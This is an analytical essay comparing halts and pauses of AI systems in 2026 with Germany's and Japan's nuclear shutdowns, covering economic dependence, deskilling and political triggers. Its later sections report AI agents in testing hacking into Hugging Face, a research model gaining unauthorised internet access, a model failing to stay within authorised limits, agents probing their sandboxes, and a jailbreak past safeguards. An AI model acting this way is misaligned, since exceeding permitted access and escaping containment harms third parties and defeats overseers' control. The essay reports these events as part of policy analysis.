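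In a speech to business leaders in January 2026, Merz called the nuclear exit a strategic mistake and said that Germany did not have enough generating capacity, as ERR's *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga* reports. But he did not propose to reopen the reactors. A few weeks later he called the exit "irreversible" and said he regretted it.

Others in his party disagree. In April Jens Spahn, who leads the conservatives in parliament, called for a review of whether the last reactors could return. He estimated that bringing them back would cost €9–10 billion and compared this with the €30–50 billion that other countries spend on a new plant. The Christian Democrats had promised such a review before the 2025 election but could not get it into their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats, who oppose nuclear power. The Social Democrats rejected Spahn's idea at once. The far-right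 AfD wants to stop the dismantling but has no obvious majority for it.

In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that a restart was technically feasible and sensible. They argued that Germany still had the sites, many components and enough skilled people, and that similar reactors were running abroad. Their requests, listed in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), included a halt to dismantling and changes to the Atomic Energy Act. They accepted that the present owners did not want to run reactors again, but said only the law was keeping other investors away.

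The managers relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group, a pro-nuclear think tank, which claims that up to 14 reactors could return. Parlamentní listy's *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit?* says the first could supply power in 2031 at €37 per megawatt-hour, compared with a wholesale price of about €90. A 1.4 GW reactor produces about 11 TWh a year, so on these figures each would earn almost €600 million a year above its costs.

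Despite the large potential profit, Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who says he isn't against nuclear power in principle, sees nobody willing to restart the old plants or build new ones. The managers may be right that the law is the reason, but changing it would not remove the political risk. Parliament withdrew the 2010 extension within eight months and owed the utilities no compensation for the extension itself, so any investor would want to know what the next government might do.

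The schedule also looks optimistic. Genkai 3 took nearly five years from application to restart, even though it was intact and its owner wanted to run it again. A German reactor would also need replacement components, a new licence and a long-overdue safety review. One or two of the best-preserved plants might restart within four years if parliament changed the law soon, but it is hard to believe that 14 could, especially since several stopped in 2011 and their owners have been dismantling them for years.

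A democracy can change its laws, as Germany's nuclear industry association argues when it objects to the word "irreversible", but dismantling a reactor is harder to undo. An idle reactor can still be brought back, though doing so becomes less worthwhile each year as staff leave and the reactor's remaining life runs down. Each component that workers remove makes a return more expensive, until rebuilding the old reactor costs about as much as building a new one and a change in the law can no longer bring it back.

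Some German supporters of nuclear power now look to small new reactors. In September 2026 n-tv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that the economy ministry's own experts were sceptical of these reactors and considered them "not yet marketable". In November the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a bigger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). Parliament would have to lift the ban on new reactors that it passed in 2002 before any could be built.

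## What happened when AI systems were actually halted?

Governments and companies have halted AI systems several times, on a much smaller scale than the nuclear shutdowns. In 2023 action by Italy's data protection authority led to a four-week block on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2026 a US export-control order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Both were deployment halts. From August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training, and these were partial development pauses.

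| Halt | Who decided | Legal basis | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | Privacy law | One chatbot in one country | 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export control law | Two models worldwide | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's first pause | The company | None needed | One kind of training on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
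| OpenAI's second pause | The company | None needed | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October 2026 |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March, four months after ChatGPT's public release, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the decision to a security fault that month that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The authority also saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was complying, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

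A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so on 31 March OpenAI blocked all connections from Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

Italians could still use some other AI tools. GitHub Copilot, which completes code for programmers and runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Economists who studied the block also list Google's chatbot Bard as available, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google did not launch Bard in Europe until July. Italians could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

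### What the block cost programmers

Programmers' losses are the easiest to measure, because many programmers work in public on GitHub, a website that stores software projects and records the time of every change. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published before the block ended, compared the output of about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with that of 6,400 in Austria and France. If Italian output fell by more than Austrian and French output over the same days, the paper attributed the difference to the block, assuming that the groups' output would otherwise have moved together.

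The study found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. The drop was much smaller than that figure, which people still quote, makes it sound. "Output" here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish. On a given day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or another organisation published a release, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the 50% drop means roughly a dozen fewer people published a release on each of the two days. Total activity and the amount of code submitted did not change significantly, nor did any measure among users who listed no organisation.

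Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and were higher than expected over the whole week. The number of people using hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost output because they spent time regaining access. That would fit a two-day dip, although a developer who publishes on Wednesday instead of Monday has lost little.

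Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which did not confirm the dip. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and uses four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or a request.

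Less experienced users became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The economists think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, but they can't rule out that it simply distracted them. They counted anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a rough measure.

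A few days may be too short to show what people lose when a tool disappears. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT lowered Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%, counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. These developers also took up fewer new programming languages. They found that ChatGPT had mainly improved beginners' productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

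Both results could be right if beginners did well for a couple of days and then missed the tool, and the gain in the 2024 paper did shrink after the second day. The longer study is more useful for estimating the losses from a halt, since it covers the whole block. A loss of 6.4% over four weeks is about one and a quarter working days per developer. That average includes people who never used ChatGPT and people who bypassed the block. If, say, a third of developers had depended on it and the others lost nothing, those who depended on it would have lost 19% on average.

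### What investors made of it

Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the four-week ban, shares of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or help with, such as professional services and information firms, did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. This estimate adjusts for how similar companies performed elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer firms lost the most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

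The 9% fall is too large to be explained by four weeks without ChatGPT. If a share costs 20 times a company's yearly profit per share, one month's profit is worth about 0.4% of the share price, so even a firm that earned nothing in April 2023 should have lost far less than 9%. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had started to worry about stricter regulation in the long run. That seems likely if the block caused the fall, but something else may have been hurting Italian technology firms that spring.

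The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. These are more believable effects of losing a tool for a month.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

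Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It had held back an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. In the launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model of the same class, made safe for general use. The company had tested the safeguards with the US government before the launch, and a person close to the company said the government had approved the model's release.

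Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Its central demand, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that until further notice Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

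The order did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. But it took effect at once, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In Italy, too, the authority had banned less than the whole service, and the developer switched the service off because it could not comply any other way.

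The government's reasons are not entirely clear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that Lutnick cited the law on such uses without explaining why these two models needed restricting. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns about Fable 5.

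Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, and gave users nothing that other public models couldn't. It argued that if recalling a model for this reason became the general standard, practically every new release in the industry would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts.

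Anthropic's argument that the order was disproportionate is fairly strong if its description of the jailbreak is accurate, but Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back. It was also already in a dispute with the government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, so it is hard to know how far the jailbreak alone explains the order.

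The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others pointed out that customers use AI models remotely, so nobody exports the model itself, and that the export rules do not cover remote access. Germany relied on a similarly doubtful power when it shut eight reactors in 2011. Anthropic and the reactor owners all complied first, after which Anthropic negotiated and RWE, one of the owners, went to court.

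The negotiations took less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

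While the order was in force, both models would have stayed off by default, like a Japanese reactor after its inspection. But Anthropic had to satisfy only one department, which was apparently willing to make a deal.

### What Fable 5's users lost

The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to one of those or move to a competitor. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not quantify it.

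Each customer probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. The company said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but hardly any of them could have reorganised their work around it by then. They lost an improvement and went back to what they had used the week before. Firms that had built their software around a model for two years would have found it much harder to give up, even for 19 days.

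The Fable halt was also more thorough than the Italian one. Italians with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT through a country where it worked, but Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off at the source, so a VPN didn't help. A developer's home government therefore has far more control than any other government, because it needs the cooperation of only one company and doesn't have to police users.

The next such order might be narrower. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the United States could cut off only foreign users, which would make an order much less disruptive at home. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners,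 which is closer to the Japanese prime minister's request at Hamaoka than to the letter Anthropic received.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI's pauses began with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) it was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

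According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused research use of its most advanced models right after the incident wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It then let projects resume one by one under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that improves a model through feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

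Much else continued, including smaller training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the company had not paused all research or training, and had not paused its products for customers, so someone who used ChatGPT every day that August might not have noticed any change.

OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost" and delays to its research, but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for a separate expense, the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some of the cost of the security measures is permanent, because OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Japan's reactors similarly restarted only with expensive new safety equipment, but OpenAI wrote its own conditions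 for resuming and decided itself whether it had met them.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. This pause was broader and covered the training of the company's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, which puts the start at about 20 September. Since OpenAI mentions only internal use, customers apparently kept their access this time as well. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments,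 fixed the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access.

OpenAI disclosed all this on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. Anyone could follow how many Japanese reactors were running, but outsiders learn about a training pause mostly from what the company chooses to announce. However, the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

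In late September, while the second pause was still on, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on the model yet, so this was more like cancelling a reactor before it opens than closing one. The decision presumably cost OpenAI some revenue, and other companies may have gained customers from the delay.

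### What kept running

These cases show that an AI system can be stopped once it is in use. OpenAI cut off Italy one day after the authority's decision, and Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours of a letter. Both were faster than the closure of Hamaoka or of Germany's oldest reactors. Switching off a model is physically easy, and the developer can switch it back on just as quickly because the model does not physically change while it is off.

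The AI halts are much weaker evidence about entrenchment. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and Fable 5 was three days old, whereas Japan and Germany had been running reactors for decades. All the halts were also short. Four weeks is long enough for programmers to feel the loss of a tool, but far too short for a company to have to rehire the people whose work the tool had taken over.

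None of these halts left a country without AI services. Italians could still use Copilot and VPNs, Fable 5's customers could still use the older Claude models, and the training pauses took no services away from the public. Each deployment halt was like shutting down one or two reactors while the rest of the fleet kept running. A halt on the scale of Japan's in May 2012 would have to stop every supplier's models at about the same time, which no government has tried.

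## Could an economy run without AI as Japan ran without reactors?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that proposing to pause AI today is like proposing to pause electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology among many, but pausing it would have held up progress on most of the others, and Barnett expects AI to matter in the same way. He points out that simple growth models predict that economic growth will rise at least tenfold once AI can substitute for human labour. If these models are right, a country that stopped AI would give up most of its potential growth.

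Japan still had electricity after shutting down its reactors because it had old oil and gas plants to spare. Whether an economy could run without AI may depend on whether AI is like the reactors, one of several ways to get work done, or like electricity, which nothing could have replaced.

At present, AI is more like Japan's reactors than like electricity itself. Five years ago, people did nearly all the tasks that companies now give to AI, and few firms have let those people go. If AI came to do most of the work in an economy, it would be more like electricity, because nothing else could take over that much work in time.

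But this reply answers only half of Barnett's argument. In 1880 hardly anyone had electric light, so a pause would have disrupted almost nobody's day, though it would have deprived people of the progress of later decades. His comparison is therefore about pausing development, whereas Japan's experience is mostly relevant to halting deployment, which takes away something people already use.

### The shortfall when AI stops

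The cost of a deployment halt depends on how much work is left undone. The formula for a power shortage can be adapted to estimate this:

shortfall = lost output − what older models can do − what people can do − what can wait

An economy could fall back on older AI models only if the halt spared them. Delays would be easier to tolerate than in an electricity shortage, because a grid has to meet demand at every moment, while a report or a software update can often wait a week.

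Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. A clerk processes 20 claims a week, or 22 with overtime, and customers would accept a delay on 50 of the claims. At first AI handles 100 claims and 45 clerks handle the rest. Some years later AI handles 800 and only ten clerks are left. Older models can do 60% of what the newest ones do.

| Claims per week | Low dependence, all AI off | High dependence, all AI off | High dependence, only the newest models off |
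|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Older models can do | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Clerks can add with overtime | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Can wait | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shortfall | none | 730 | 250 |

On these assumptions, the insurer can cope with losing all AI if AI handles no more than about 14% of its claims. If older models stay available, the limit is 30%. The shortfall grows faster than AI use because every claim that moves to AI adds to the possible loss and reduces the staff who could make up for it.

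A long halt is worse, because postponed claims pile up and the insurer eventually has to process them. Once the 50 claims could no longer wait, the insurer with low dependence would be ten claims a week short, which one new clerk could handle. The insurer with high dependence would need about 40 new clerks on top of its ten, while every other insurer was looking for clerks too.

Work is also less interchangeable than electricity. Any power plant can supply any customer its lines reach, but a spare accountant can't fill in for a radiologist. An economy might have enough spare workers in total and still have a severe shortage in a few occupations.

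### How much firms rely on AI now

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the survey period that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the rise came after early May, since the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% in the months up to then.

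These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. The next results may be harder to compare because the questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October to comply with an executive order.

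But a firm can use AI without depending on it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms that have noticed no effect could presumably cope without AI.

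Small businesses show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 firms whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. The survey found that 86% of the firms used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Dependence is probably growing fastest where firms use AI agents, because an agent carries out a whole task, while a chatbot only helps an employee with it. According to McKinsey figures in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

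AI developers may rely on AI more than anyone else. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even this figure measures use rather than dependence. Anthropic's engineers could presumably still write code themselves, though no one knows how much slower they would be.

Surveys of firms are of limited help here. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 75% of small-business users said limits on access would hurt their bottom line. The chamber represents businesses, so it has an interest in that answer. A firm can also lose money without a tool but keep operating, as Japan's utilities did for years without their reactors.

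### What people did when AI was gone

The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 provided a test of what happens when people lose an AI system. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 GitHub users who had tried the model in the three days before it disappeared, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Most of the Fable users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a common coding test.

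The switch made almost no difference. Hua measured the share of the developers' proposed code changes that were accepted into a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The developers proposed about five changes a day both before the launch and during the suspension. After the model came back, they used it for 27% of their AI-assisted changes, down from 82% in its first three days.

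This is a weak test of what Fable 5 was worth, though. More than 90% of changes were already being accepted before the launch, which left little room for improvement. Acceptance is also poor evidence of code quality, because 95% of a sample of 2,019 changes were approved by the people who wrote them. Hua's result does suggest that older models can make up for nearly all the loss when a new model disappears within days of its launch. Losing the tool altogether does more harm, judging by the 6.4% drop in productivity that Bonabi and colleagues estimated for Italian developers during the ChatGPT block.

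*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to go without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for four working days. The participants put tasks off or dropped them, worked longer hours and lowered their standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Some asked other people for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a burden, and two found it more useful than the chatbot.

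Much of the work left undone in those four days could wait. One participant said she would start on it as soon as the study was over, but she could not have relied on that plan in a six-month halt. Another said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen people for their dependence on AI, and six of the ten were students, so the study illustrates heavy reliance but doesn't measure how common it is.

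### How the fallbacks decay

Japan's old oil plants could take over from the reactors because utilities had kept them in working order. Nobody is responsible for maintaining the ability to work without AI, and firms can lose it without deciding to.

So far most of the staff are still there. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. But firms may be cutting back by not hiring, which is harder to see. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI, and that skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff. If AI were halted, firms could try to rehire former employees, but where they had skipped a hire they might have no trained person to call back. TEPCO had a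 similar shortage of experienced staff when it restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6.

Companies are also rebuilding their systems around AI. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with AI coding agents. If the agents became unavailable, that software would keep running, but when something broke, an employee would have to fix code that perhaps nobody at the company had read.

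Loss of skill is the most studied of these problems, and the best-known evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Afterwards, the centres used the system only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the system was introduced.

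Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had started using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when they worked without it. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

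*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. That number did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing statistical significance, which weakens the last objection. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

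Budzyń and colleagues mention another complication that seems more serious. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have been healthier. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. If lost skill explained the whole decline, the AI should have made up for more of it, so some of the decline probably had another cause.

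*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and proposes giving an AI tool to teams in random order. Researchers could then compare, in the same month, teams that had used it for different lengths of time, so that a busy season would affect them all.

A Norwegian trial came closer to a real halt, because its doctors lost the AI completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% of patients before and 36.3% after.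 Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would be good news for anyone planning a halt. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Reliance could also build up over years. The Polish study covered only the first few months of AI use, and most of the Norwegian doctors did only about 100 examinations with the AI.

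Evidence from other work is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, the Polish one. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal exercise in a cancer clinic, where a couple of specialists planned radiation treatments without their usual AI. They succeeded, but took longer than they once had. One compared it to having "unlearned some optimizations".

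People who learn a job with AI from the start may be a bigger worry than experts whose skills fade. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a study of high school students who solved more problems with an AI tutor but, after losing it, scored below classmates who had never had one. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. The AI users did better with help than they later did alone, so a manager who judges staff by their work with AI will probably overestimate what they could do during a halt.

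Firms could deliberately maintain their fallbacks. One cancer doctor in the clinic plans at least one treatment a week without AI to stay in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats such practice as an investment that lowers output today, because the AI is faster or more accurate, but builds skill the firm may need later. The paper adds that workers value jobs in which they learn, so a firm might allow practice partly to attract them. Still, a competitor that skips the practice will have lower costs in every year without a halt. Japan's utilities retired their old oil plants for much the same reason.

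### What a development pause would cost

A development pause creates no shortfall of this kind. The insurer in the example would keep all its models and process every claim. As with a freeze on new reactors, people would miss out on the benefits of systems that developers would otherwise have built.

Estimates of that cost vary widely. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. If a one-year pause delayed all of that gain by a year, productivity would be about 0.5% lower than otherwise. That is roughly comparable with the 0.5% to 0.7% of GDP that Japan paid for replacement fuel in fiscal 2013. The actual loss would be smaller, because much of the gain would come from firms learning to use models that already exist.

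On Barnett's assumptions the cost is much higher. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 20%, and a pause delays this by one year. At the end of that year the economy is 1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 85% of the size it would have been, a loss of 15% that continues until the economy catches up. That is thirty times the executives' figure. Estimating the cost of a pause therefore requires predicting how capable AI would have become, and the executives and Barnett are imagining very different systems.

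Investors would lose as well. Fullstory's page gives a forecast of $2.7 trillion for AI spending in 2026. Much of the equipment could keep running existing models during a pause, but companies that had built data centres expecting better models would earn less than planned.

These costs are likely to grow with time. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause becomes harder as AI approaches human ability, because there is much more money to be made by continuing. He also thinks job losses could turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh that incentive.

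A development pause would slow the growth of dependence on AI but not stop it, since most firms have yet to make full use of the models they have. The insurer could go from handling a tenth of its claims with AI to handling half without any new model, and before it reached half it would become unable to withstand a deployment halt. To stay able to withstand one, it would have to keep employing clerks who handle ordinary claims without AI, even in years when AI could do the work for less.

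## Would an accident with AI create the political conditions for a halt?

Even if a country could manage without AI, someone would still have to order the halt. Several well-known people in the field expect an accident to be the reason. They often call it AI's "Chernobyl moment", meaning a disaster so visible that the public and governments turn against the technology. They disagree about what would happen next, and some see a benefit in such an accident.

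### What people expect from a "Chernobyl moment"

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said in February 2026 that AI runs a real risk of a moment like the 1937 burning of the airship Hindenburg, which left airships "a dead technology", according to Futurism. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he called such a disaster "very plausible" because companies face "unbearable" commercial pressure to release products they haven't tested enough.

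If an accident ended AI development the way one ended passenger airships, the effect would be much bigger than Fukushima's on nuclear power. But airships carried few passengers and aeroplanes were already replacing them, so people lost very little by giving them up. Even Chernobyl didn't make the Soviet Union or West Germany abandon nuclear reactors.

AI companies also worry about a backlash. *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), an article on the conservative website PJ Media, relays October reporting by Axios. Executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders thought it would come within six to twelve months. Several companies were jointly rehearsing how they would respond if the public and Congress then pressed the government to shut them down. The timing is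 little more than a guess, but the rehearsals suggest that the companies take the possibility of a halt seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects such an accident by the end of 2027, perhaps an attack that causes a huge blackout or stops the financial system for a week, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Conti correnti bloccati, "verso una Chernobyl dell'Intelligenza artificiale"*. He hopes some good would come of it, and thinks the world would recover and people would finally pay attention. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that when asked which people he meant, he said the world's leaders, except Trump.

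Stephen Casper, a computer scientist soon to be a professor of public policy at Harvard, told a conference in Beijing that almost everyone in the field could agree that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment. He did not elaborate, according to Mediafax's *Cercetătorii se tem că ar putea urma o catastrofă globală*. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that he would welcome treaties to slow AI down but thinks they are politically out of reach for now, and that he wants people to be prepared for a big incident that changes the debate. He would slow the companies with stricter requirements, higher taxes and more liability for harm.

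### How governments reacted in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing is a first, rather weak test of these expectations. In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, published on 24 July, the London think tank Chatham House complained that Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was what a model had done.

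Alarm grew in September, and much of it came from inside the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter used the same phrase. BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes the heads of the labs as calling for a pause, which goes further than Amodei's essay.

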